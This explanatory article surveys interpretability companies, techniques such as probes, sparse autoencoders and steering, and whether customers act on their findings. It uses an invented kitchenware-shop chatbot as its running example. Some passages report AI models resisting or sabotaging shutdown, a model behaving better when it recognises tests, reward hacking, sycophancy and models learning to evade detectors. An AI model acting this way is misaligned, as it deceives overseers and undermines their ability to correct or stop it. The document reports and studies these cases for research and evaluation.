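# Commercial interpretability companies and whether customers act on their findings

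## What interpretability companies sell, and what counts as acting on a finding

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, by examining its internal workings as well as its answers. Much of the older work dealt with models small enough for a person to follow, such as decision trees, or estimated how much each input contributed to a model's result. Large language models are harder to interpret because training sets billions of numbers inside them, and no engineer chooses those numbers one by one. As a result, the people who run a chatbot can often see that it misbehaves but not why.

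Since 2023 several start-ups have offered to explain, for a fee, why AI models behave as they do. They market to businesses that deploy language models, developers that train them, and scientists whose models work on DNA, disease or materials. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, advertises "novel methods to understand, debug, and design your AI model". Nonprofits build similar tools and give them away.

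A customer can buy all of this and change nothing, or make a change that a cheaper tool would also have led to. Telling these outcomes apart requires a basic understanding of what the tools do.

### Four techniques and one leaking chatbot

In this invented example, an online kitchenware shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders. The shop built it by fine-tuning (further training) an open language model, which anyone can download, on 4,000 old support tickets. About once in every 200 conversations, the chatbot gives a customer someone else's home address.

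A language model cuts text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is usually thousands of numbers long, but if it had only three, "Mill" in "14 Mill Lane" might be (0.9, 0.2, 1.4) and "mill" in "pepper mill" might be (0.8, −1.1, 0.3). Earlier layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words, and part of the difference reflects that only the first "Mill" belongs to an address. Nobody could tell that from reading the numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about a model's computations but, as raw numbers, "opaque to a human reader".

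A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. The common kind is a weighted sum. If a is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the token belongs to an address. To find w and b, the shop's engineers mark the addresses in a few thousand messages, run the messages through the chatbot, save the activations and fit the weights that best separate the marked tokens from the rest. Suppose they get w = (0, 2, 2) and b = −1. The Mill in "14 Mill Lane" then scores 0.90 and the pepper mill 0.07. A rule that blanks out every token above 0.5 hides the address before the customer sees it. A filter like this, which checks the inputs or outputs of a deployed model, is a guardrail.

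The probe is attractive because it costs little to run. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only one short sum per token and almost no delay. The usual alternative, LLM-as-judge, prompts a language model to classify each reply, so the customer has to pay to run that model on every message. The shop could spend even less by searching replies for a number followed by a capitalised word and "Lane" or "Road". Any simpler method that the customer could have used instead is called a baseline. Goodfire has built probes for personal data with the Japanese online retailer Rakuten. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) extends the technique to reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns its reward by cheating on the task.

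Probing requires access to a model's activations, but a company that uses a closed model over the internet receives only text. One workaround is a sidecar model, a small model that processes the same conversation and whose activations engineers can read. A probe on the sidecar is good enough for spotting an address, but it cannot show why the main model leaked one, because it measures only how the sidecar processed the text.

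A probe also detects only a property that somebody chose in advance. When the shop does not know what to look for, it needs a way to list what the activations contain. The individual numbers are a poor guide, because one number may help represent many unrelated things. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains why, using a three-dimensional space as an example. Such a space has room for three directions at right angles to one another, so a network can store three concepts in it without overlap. A fourth concept must overlap with the others, which causes interference. But if each concept comes up only rarely, two seldom occur together, so the network loses little by storing more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

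The standard tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list with few entries active at once. Each entry is a feature. In the textbook version, an encoder computes f = max(0, E·a + c), where E is a large table of weights, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations as â = D·f + d. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

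|a − â|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part measures how much information the rewriting lost. The rest is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with every active feature, so training produces lists that are mostly zeros. No one specifies the features beforehand. After training, a researcher reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and names it, or a language model does this in bulk.

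In the shop's case, suppose one feature responds strongly to street names and another to text that staff once pasted into support tickets from courier emails. When the chatbot leaks an address, both features are strong at once. The engineers check the 4,000 tickets and find that 212 contain the address of a customer other than the one who wrote in. The shop already knew that its chatbot leaked addresses, but not that its own training data had taught the chatbot to do so. Here, a finding means specific information like this about a model or its data, which the customer did not have before and which was obtained by interpretability.

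People disagree about how far to trust a feature's name. Guide Labs, a start-up, cites experiments in which SAEs with randomised parts scored as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, and others in which a different random starting point produced a different set of features. The company sells a rival approach, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the results it cites come from outside the company. Opinion at Goodfire has shifted. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly, without training a second model to untangle them. The next month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely.

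Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken a different approach. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one language model turns an activation into a sentence or two of plain text, a second model rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for reconstructing it accurately. With such a tool, the shop's engineers might read that the chatbot was treating an old courier email as part of the present order. They would still need to check this description, because nothing in the training objective explicitly requires it to be faithful. Anthropic's researchers corroborated their own case studies with independent methods.

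Steering offers one kind of check. It changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs:

a′ = a + α·v,

where v is a direction, for instance the one that the SAE's decoder assigns to a feature, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the shop's engineers subtract the pasted-email direction and the leaks stop, they have causal evidence that the feature matters, where before they had a coincidence. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discussed a real example in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight, language models consistently answer yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron that rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, with no side effects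 by Goodfire's account.

Steering can also be sold as a product, but it has worked less well that way. Users of Ember, an earlier Goodfire demonstration, found that a weak push did nothing and a strong one produced gibberish. Balsam attributes this to the geometry of models' representations. For example, models tend to represent the days of the week as a circle, and a straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle, where there is no day. In the shop's case, subtracting the direction for addresses in general may stop the chatbot from confirming a customer's own address, which it is supposed to do. Balsam calls steering "cheating" as a solution because it proves that a mechanism matters but doesn't repair the model itself.

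Guide Labs goes further and argues that researchers should stop trying to decipher finished models. Its language model Steerling-8B has human-readable concepts built into its structure from the start of training, so a user can trace each piece of output to concepts, parts of the prompt and similar passages in the training data. Guide Labs says the model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs in the range of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. A shop that wanted this would have to replace its chatbot's model, which is a larger purchase than a probe. In its demonstration of steering, the company raises the concept "Marine Sea Life" to get more fish into an answer about African wildlife, but concedes that a user can often achieve the same by rewording the prompt. It bases its commercial case instead on suppressing concepts, where it considers prompts less reliable.

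### Who sells what

Goodfire offers the widest range of these techniques. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, Eric Ho, Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Its main product is Silico, software built around an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. The agent's tools include probes, SAEs and data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to training examples. Goodfire pitches Silico to teams that train or fine-tune models of any type. The uses it lists include diagnosing failures before they reach production and checking whether a prediction is based on real biology or an accidental pattern in the dataset.

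Guide Labs calls itself a "product-focused research company". At launch, it described its intended users as a doctor who wants to know why a medical model proposes a diagnosis, a loan officer checking whether a model relies on race or gender, and a biologist adjusting the properties of a generated protein. These people mostly use models' answers rather than build models, which sets the company apart from Goodfire. Guide Labs' platform, Clarity, opened as an invitation-only research preview in June 2026 and looks like an ordinary chatbot with an explanations panel and a steering button.

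Leap Labs has moved furthest from its first idea. It initially announced a "universal interpretability engine", which would take in a model, ideally with its training data, and return a readable account of what the model had learned. *The Discovery Engine* introduced its later product, which combines deep learning with interpretability to find patterns in a scientist's dataset. The customer does not need to own a model or be interested in one. Leap Labs says the product returns a list of patterns with conditions, effect sizes, p-values adjusted for multiple testing, and a judgement on whether each pattern is new to the literature. The entry *Leap Labs* on the job board of Speedinvest, an investor, gives 2023 as the founding year.

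Tilde Research and Simplex are more like research labs than vendors. Tilde Research, based in San Francisco, presents interpretability mainly as a guide to its own decisions about model architecture and training. The jobs site Simplify, on its page *Tilde Research*, dates the company to 2024 and credits it with tools for controlling models at deployment, which is weak evidence that it has a product. Simplex was new when Filan (2024) interviewed its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, in episode *36* of the podcast AXRP. It uses a branch of physics to predict the geometry of a network's activations from the structure of its training data. Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, describes it as a research organisation and a grantee of the funder Astera, and Simplex has publicly asked for donations. It is included here because it works on the same problems as the vendors, but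 it is unlikely to have paying customers.

Transluce, which launched in October 2024, describes itself as a nonprofit research lab with a mission to advance an industry standard for responsible deployment. It counts among its achievements Docent, a framework for analysing the behaviour of AI agents at scale. Because Docent analyses behaviour, it falls partly outside interpretability in the narrow sense.

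| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Product | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2024 | Public benefit corporation | Silico platform; research for clients | Teams that train or fine-tune models |
| Guide Labs | 2024 or earlier | Venture-funded company | Steerling-8B model; Clarity platform | Specialists in medicine, lending and biology; companies wanting a model for their field |
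| Leap Labs | 2023 | Start-up company | Discovery Engine | Scientists with datasets |
| Tilde Research | 2024 | Company | Research on model design; control tools | Model developers |
| Simplex | 2024 or earlier | Grant-funded research organisation | Research | AI safety researchers |
| Transluce | 2024 | Nonprofit | Docent and other open tools | Developers, evaluators and the public |

### Five forms of sale

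Companies can sell the same technique in very different ways, and how they sell it affects what an outsider can later learn about the result.

Leap Labs sells through a hosted programming interface, so the customer's software sends data to Leap Labs' computers and receives the analysis back. Leap Labs charges one credit ($1) per megabyte of data for each round of analysis, with a minimum of one credit. Two rounds on a 10.5-megabyte file cost $21. Runs are free if the customer accepts a single round and lets Leap Labs publish the results in a public gallery. At these prices, a scientist can buy an analysis out of curiosity and forget about it, and Leap Labs may never learn what the scientist did with it.

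Silico is a software platform where the customer's staff direct the research. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, put the price at $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers. According to Balsam, that buys computing credits for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and customers with their own machines can connect those instead. Any findings are made by the customer's staff, so the seller knows only that an account is active unless the customer chooses to share more.

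By contrast, researchers whom a company embeds with a client see the client's model, the meetings and often the decision. Goodfire calls these staff "forward-deployed", and Labenz says such engagements can easily reach seven figures. Balsam expects the engagements to continue alongside Silico because he thinks better research agents make skilled operators more valuable. Embedded researchers are best placed to know whether a finding changed anything, but their employer has a financial interest in the answer.

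A fourth arrangement is the custom model, where interpretability is part of the product. Goodfire invited a few "design partners" who wanted interpretable models of their own in its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, and Guide Labs seeks partners on similar terms. If the finished model works well, it is very hard to tell how much of that is due to any particular finding and how much to good data and competent engineering.

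Finally, free tools come with no contract and often no record of who uses them. Download counts show how widely a tool has spread, but a researcher can learn whether a user acted on a finding only if that user wrote about it.

### Adopting a tool and acting on a finding

The shop could instead adopt a tool without ever hearing about the 212 tickets. It would buy an address probe, run it on every reply and mask whatever scores above the threshold. Customers would stop seeing other people's addresses. The shop would have changed its deployment and may have spent its money well. But it would have learned nothing new about its chatbot, and if it fine-tuned a new model on the same tickets next year, that model would leak addresses too.

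Acting on a finding, as distinct from adopting a tool, means changing a model, a dataset, an experiment or a deployment because of what interpretability revealed. The shop does this when it learns about the tickets and deletes them. An adopted tool can also produce findings to act on. The shop might learn from a month of the probe's logs that nine in ten leaks occur in conversations about returns. If it then takes the chatbot off returns, it has acted on a finding.

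Neither an adopted tool nor a finding is inherently more valuable than the other. A dull filter that runs on millions of messages can be worth more than a striking discovery about one dataset. But they need different evidence. An adopted tool should be compared on accuracy, speed and cost with other tools that do the same job, while judging a finding requires knowing what the customer would have done without it. Five levels of evidence describe how close a case comes to establishing that.

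1. The seller demonstrates a method on an open model. An interpretability company shows that its SAE can pick out addresses in a model anyone can download. The shop is not involved.
2. A client receives a finding about its own model or data. The company examines the shop's chatbot and reports that leaks coincide with the pasted-email feature, and that 212 tickets contain a third party's address.
3. The client tests the finding. The shop fine-tunes one copy of the model without the 212 tickets and another without 212 tickets chosen at random. Over 10,000 test conversations the first copy leaks 3 addresses and the second 49.
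4. The client changes a model, dataset, experiment or deployment because of the finding. The shop deletes the tickets and puts the retrained chatbot into service.
5. There is evidence that the change would not have happened with a baseline. The shop had already searched its tickets for postcodes and street names and found nothing amiss, because staff had described the addresses in loose prose ("the blue house behind the chapel").

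Using a tool, however widely, does not by itself reach level 4, because that level requires a finding. The levels also need not come in order. A client in a hurry may make a change without testing the finding first. That client has still acted on the finding, though the case is weaker evidence that the finding was true. A test can also refute a finding, in which case it is sensible for the client to leave its model alone. Such cases are probably underreported, since sellers have little reason to publish them.

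Level 5 is the most demanding. If an ordinary text search for postcodes had found 205 of the 212 tickets in an afternoon, the shop's case would stop at level 4. The finding would still be true, and the shop would have acted on it and improved the chatbot, but an engineer who started by searching the training data for what was leaking would have got nearly the same result without paying for interpretability work. A benchmark on which a probe beats an LLM judge by a few points does not establish level 5 either, because the client might have made the same change using the slightly worse tool. The best evidence is a baseline that the client tried, with reasonable effort, before or alongside the interpretability work. A comparison with a baseline that the seller chose and tuned is weaker evidence.

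For a case at any level, it also matters whether the client paid. Payment shows that somebody with a budget expected the work to be useful, though not that it was. A free collaboration can produce excellent science and still provide little evidence of demand. The terms companies use for their clients make payment hard to establish. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* refers to working with customers, while its funding announcement says that it has "partnered with industry leaders" and names the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. A partner may be a paying client, a co-author or both.

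How much a case counts also depends on who reports the change. An account by the client's own staff, on the client's site or in a paper they signed, counts for more than the seller's summary. A description that doesn't name the client counts for least, because nobody outside can check it. For example, Goodfire reports that it worked with a robotics team and traced unstable behaviour in the team's model to brittle internal features. That puts the case at level 2, based only on the seller's account. Only the team could say whether it retrained its model, bought better sensors or did nothing.

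## Four views of what interpretability is worth to a customer

Interpretability companies and researchers disagree about how far up the five levels a customer should expect to get. Goodfire's founders expect customers to pay for tools that explain and repair models. Guide Labs considers those tools unreliable on ordinary models and builds a different kind of model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested one of the main techniques against cheaper methods and found that it usually performed worse. The nonprofit Transluce thinks much of a finding's value depends on who else gets to see it.

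### The sellers' case for looking inside

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), chief executive Eric Ho begins with OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which made the chatbot flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act impulsively. Expert testers had complained beforehand that the model felt "off", but OpenAI released it anyway and learned of the problem from users. Ho argues that OpenAI's tests, which looked only at outputs, gave it little insight into what it had changed inside the model. Better tools might have let its staff trace the testers' vague complaint to a specific cause.

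Proponents of this view argue that output tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. Whatever causes a failure must be present in the model's weights and activations, and researchers can record all of these and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which biologists can't do with a living brain. They have found structure there. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Engineers should therefore be able to build tools that trace a model's faults to their source and help fix them, like those programmers already have for software. As businesses give models more serious work, they will want such tools before they trust the results.

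Ho compares output testing to a clinical trial, which shows how patients respond to a drug, and interpretability to the biochemistry that explains how the drug works. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Roelof Botha objected that people made good use of medicines and engines long before they understood the chemistry or physics. Ho conceded that steam engines started the Industrial Revolution without thermodynamics. But early engines also blew up, and thermodynamics made them safer and much better. This is a good argument for funding the science but a weaker one for buying its products now, because mill owners who bought engines without waiting for the theory usually benefited.

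Ho also cites a study by Owain Evans's group, which fine-tuned a model on computer code with security holes. The model then praised Hitler and talked of enslaving humanity. Ho takes this as a warning about fine-tuning models without looking inside them. But Evans's group discovered the problem by asking the model questions and reading its answers, so output testing worked in this case. The answers didn't explain why training on insecure code had changed the model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

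Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, extends the argument from repairing models to making them. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, 2026), he describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which a developer trains a model, tests it, adjusts the data and starts again. If the training data is mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate, the model improves at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate, because in ordinary training the developer has no way to teach it one without the other.

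Goodfire proposes to break each training update into SAE features. For each feature, its software measures how far the update pushes the activations in that feature's direction, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. In Goodfire's toy example, the developer can see that the update strengthens arithmetic, pirate speech and "encouraging and positive language", and choose what to keep. McGrath concedes that a developer could solve this problem in other ways, such as by generating solutions without the pirate voice. Goodfire claims that its approach has the advantage of working on each example during training and needing no extra data.

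Many researchers worry that training a model against a detector only teaches the model to evade it. McGrath agrees that this happens with crude versions. If a developer deletes the pirate direction from each update, the model learns another way to express the same thing. But Goodfire also trained a model to hallucinate less (make fewer false statements) while running the probe on a copy of the model that training could not alter. According to McGrath, the probe still detected hallucinations after billions of tokens of training.

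The weakest step in the sellers' argument is the claim that customers will pay to understand their models. OpenAI's own testers had warned it, and it could have delayed the release without buying anything. Ho's account of what interpretability would have added is hypothetical, and Goodfire acknowledges that "success is not guaranteed". McGrath likewise says that progress in designing models depends on better interpretability, since current tools such as SAEs are poor at capturing curved representations like the circle formed by the days of the week.

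### Guide Labs' case for building models differently

Julius Adebayo, co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs, agrees with the sellers that opaque models are a problem but rejects their remedy of reverse engineering. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he argued that reverse engineering had produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people could reliably steer.

The detailed case is in a company paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. The kitchenware shop's probe could detect addresses perfectly even if the chatbot didn't use that information when writing its replies. An SAE feature can help reconstruct the activations without matching any real unit of the model's computation. Researchers can also delete a word from the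 prompt and see what changes, but the model may never have been trained on prompts with missing words, so the result reveals little about the word. Madsen and colleagues attribute all these problems to training the model to predict text without also training it to have explainable internals.

Madsen and colleagues add that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside. An explanation that holds for this year's chatbot may therefore fail for next year's, which matters to any customer who retrains regularly. They accept that each method can succeed in a given case, but object that nothing guarantees it. A customer who needs only one working filter can test that filter and do without the guarantee.

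Before training a model, Guide Labs decides which concepts its explanations will use. Its software, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The company's model, Steerling-8B, learns these labels while it learns to predict text.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activations go straight to a final step that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the likelier the model is to choose the word. Steerling-8B inserts a concept module before that step. The module rebuilds the activations as a sum of the labelled concepts, about 100,000 further concepts that the model discovers for itself, and a residual containing whatever is left over. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, the score of any word y splits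 exactly into

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + φ₃(y) + … + ρ(y),

where each φ is the contribution of one concept and ρ is the contribution of the residual.

Suppose the shop used this model and wanted to know why it wrote "refund". The word's score might be 3.2, made up of 2.1 from a concept for returns policies, 0.6 from apologies, −0.3 from product specifications, 0.5 from a discovered concept and 0.3 from the residual. If an engineer switched off the returns concept, the score would fall to 1.1, which the engineer could calculate without running the model again. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using the model this way. A user traces a harmful answer to the concepts behind it and to training documents, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. A customer who did this would be acting on a finding, as defined here.

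Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training secures five conditions:

- The variables in an explanation take part in computing the output.
- The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes those variables.
- Such changes keep the model in states that its training prepared it for.
- The name of each concept accurately describes what its variable encodes.
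- The explained part accounts for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The additive design largely avoids this problem, since the concepts' contributions are part of the score. But a concept's label can be incomplete even when the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A loan officer who checked whether the model had relied on gender would see only "sports" and might approve a discriminatory decision.

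Naming is harder still for the concepts that the model discovers itself, which make up about three quarters of the total. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies each one by the vocabulary words it promotes most strongly. People therefore name these concepts after training, much as they name SAE features. But a discovered concept is certainly part of the model's computation, whereas an SAE feature may not be. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to the model's outputs, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84% includes both labelled and discovered concepts, so a customer can't tell from it how much of an explanation will be in terms that somebody defined in advance.

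The guarantee also covers only the last part of the computation. It shows which concepts raised a word's score, but the layers that activated those concepts are as hard to interpret as in any other model. When the model points to training documents, it has found passages that it represents similarly, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

Guide Labs said at its launch that interpretability need not sacrifice performance. For its 2026 paper, the company trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power and found a small penalty that stayed constant as the models grew. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters of Steerling-8B, and the paper projects that this share will fall below 1% in the largest models. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used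 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the design and the smaller amount of training, so the paired experiments are better evidence of interpretability's effect on performance, though they did not approach the scale of the largest models. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw no sign that such designs would become efficient enough for models of that scale.

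### The sceptics' case for cheaper methods

Other researchers asked whether interpretability, and SAEs in particular, helped with tasks people already wanted done. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets that each posed a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and trained classifiers on its activations. The baseline classifiers used the activations directly, with either logistic regression (the weighted sum that the shop's probe used) or one of four other standard methods. The SAE classifiers used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If features match human concepts, these classifiers should have fewer irrelevant patterns to learn.

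The researchers tested whether adding SAE classifiers to an engineer's other methods improves the final result. They simulated an engineer who, for each dataset, tries every method on validation data, picks the best and uses it on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose SAE classifiers for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without them.

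Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on poor data, where in theory they had more to offer. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half the labels, and tested classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text. On average, SAEs did not improve results under any of these conditions. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking). When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

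They also showed how easily a weak baseline can mislead. SAE classifiers that looked only at a text's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines had a good way to do the same. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that this had happened repeatedly and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

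Two of their experiments resemble what a customer might buy. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE feature led them to many wrong labels. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, another feature led them to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. A seller could report either finding, and a customer could act on it by cleaning the data. But logistic regression led to the same findings, so neither would reach level 5. The SAE's one advantage was that a single feature classified the grammar of the mislabelled sentences considerably better than the baseline did. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study one data point and do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

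In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to a commercial guardrail. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The data also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

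An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single-feature classifiers and the linear probe. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

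These results are less damaging to the sellers than they may seem, because the plain probes that outperformed the more elaborate technique read a model's activations, and interpretability companies sell them. The researcher Sam Marks argues, however, that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, because nobody learns anything from it about how the model works. By that definition, the success of plain probes is a reason to think interpretability as a whole is less necessary.

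Marks also considers the DeepMind experiment a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into concepts with nothing missing, might not produce better classifiers, because an ordinary probe is already trained on labelled examples of exactly what it should find. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where such examples are hard to get. For example, if a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies relies on gender, interpretability might remove that reliance without any data that separates gender from occupation. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words worked well in this case, so the task was easier than it had seemed. A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision about SAEs rested on several failed applications, and that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, good uses for them should be easier to find.

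In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and recommended choosing a concrete task, trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when they fail. When a Gemini model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. The team reports that the model always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Because this work required no access to the model's activations, a customer with the same problem would not have needed an interpretability vendor.

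Simple work on model internals was useful elsewhere. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Google DeepMind still recommends SAEs for discovering things that nobody knew to look for. It also acknowledges a result against its position. In the Rakuten work on personal data, SAE classifiers did better overall, though not on English text alone.

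Critics of the new strategy say it judges basic science too early. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical benefits of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability takes extra effort to examine a model's internals but has to compete with methods that skip this step, so research survives if it improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. DeepMind's team agrees that part of the field should pursue open-ended questions, but thinks too many researchers already prefer them. The objection matters less to a customer, because a company with a misbehaving chatbot is usually paying for a measurable improvement, whereas a research funder can wait ten years for understanding.

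Later work has made the SAE results less relevant to what companies now sell. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's founders were by March 2026 describing their move from SAEs to the geometry of models' representations. Goodfire's researchers have since gone back to studying individual neurons, and Anthropic's researchers turn activations into sentences. A newer tool may therefore not share the weaknesses of the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, but a customer can't assume that it beats a plain probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found that newer designs did only slightly better, a trend that was not statistically significant.

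### The public-interest case for open findings

The case for Transluce's open approach starts from the fact that a model's faults often affect people who aren't paying for the analysis. ChatGPT's flattery affected its users, and a biased lending model harms loan applicants. If an interpretability company finds such a fault under a confidential contract, its client may fix it, ignore it or stop asking for analysis. Neither the public nor other companies using the same open model can tell which.

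Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Kantamneni and colleagues could test SAEs only because other researchers had published theirs, along with the models they belonged to. If a vendor had kept its SAEs private, its clients would have had to rely on the vendor's benchmarks. When another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after clear instructions, the Google DeepMind team could only speculate about the cause because the models were closed.

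The main objection is that companies have good reasons to protect their models, training data and customers' messages, and many would refuse an examination if they expected it to be made public. A private repair is better for users than no examination. One reply is that a contract can protect a client's data and still allow publication of the fault, the method and whether the client fixed it. The client would then have a reason not to ignore the finding. How much openness developers will accept is less certain, and Transluce faces the same problem in its own terms with OpenAI.

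In the public-interest view, a finding can be valuable even if the developer doesn't act on it. Suppose ten researchers report a fault they found with an open tool, and the developer changes nothing. A vendor would consider that a failed engagement, but the result may still be quite valuable to Transluce because regulators and customers now know about the fault.

### Where the four views part

The dispute about performance is partly about how much effort goes into the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a sparse autoencoder's lead shrink when they improved the baseline, so a vendor's comparison can be accurate and still mislead a customer if the baseline was weak.

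The two companies disagree with each other, and with the sceptics, about changes to training. McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come after pretraining, when most of a model's internal structure has already formed, while Madsen and colleagues think constraints work best while that structure is forming. DeepMind's team observes that fine-tuning or better data is often enough. Goodfire proposes judging its tools by whether they make training produce the desired result. A fair test would give a second team the same budget but let it work only on the dataset.

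Sellers and sceptics of interpretability agree most about its use in science. A biologist with a DNA model often wants to discover something nobody has thought to look for, and DeepMind still recommends SAEs for that purpose. Ho adds that researchers can check what they find in a scientific model against the physical world. Goodfire cites earlier work, co-written by McGrath, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. The two sides still disagree about whether conventional statistics would have found the same patterns in the data.

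The value of interpretability is hardest to judge for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. They have the most complex models and the most to lose from a hidden fault, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ their own interpretability teams, with direct access to models and training data. Those teams have learned to distrust complicated methods in production. Google DeepMind warns, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." An outside company has to offer something that in-house staff lack, such as a better tool or an independent opinion.

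The four views imply different amounts of demand. Goodfire says its partners and customers want to design, edit and debug models reliably, and investors put $150 million into the company in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in its seed round. These sums reflect what investors expect customers to want. Ho's forecast depends heavily on future uses, such as AI systems that run power grids or make large investment decisions. If most buyers have problems as modest as the kitchenware shop's, they may never need more than a probe.

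## Guardrails and monitors in deployed language models

Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, also runs a bank, a mobile network and dozens of other services, and it offers customers an AI agent that works across them. People type names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses into the agent. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before a message went any further, partly to keep them from the outside companies whose models it uses.

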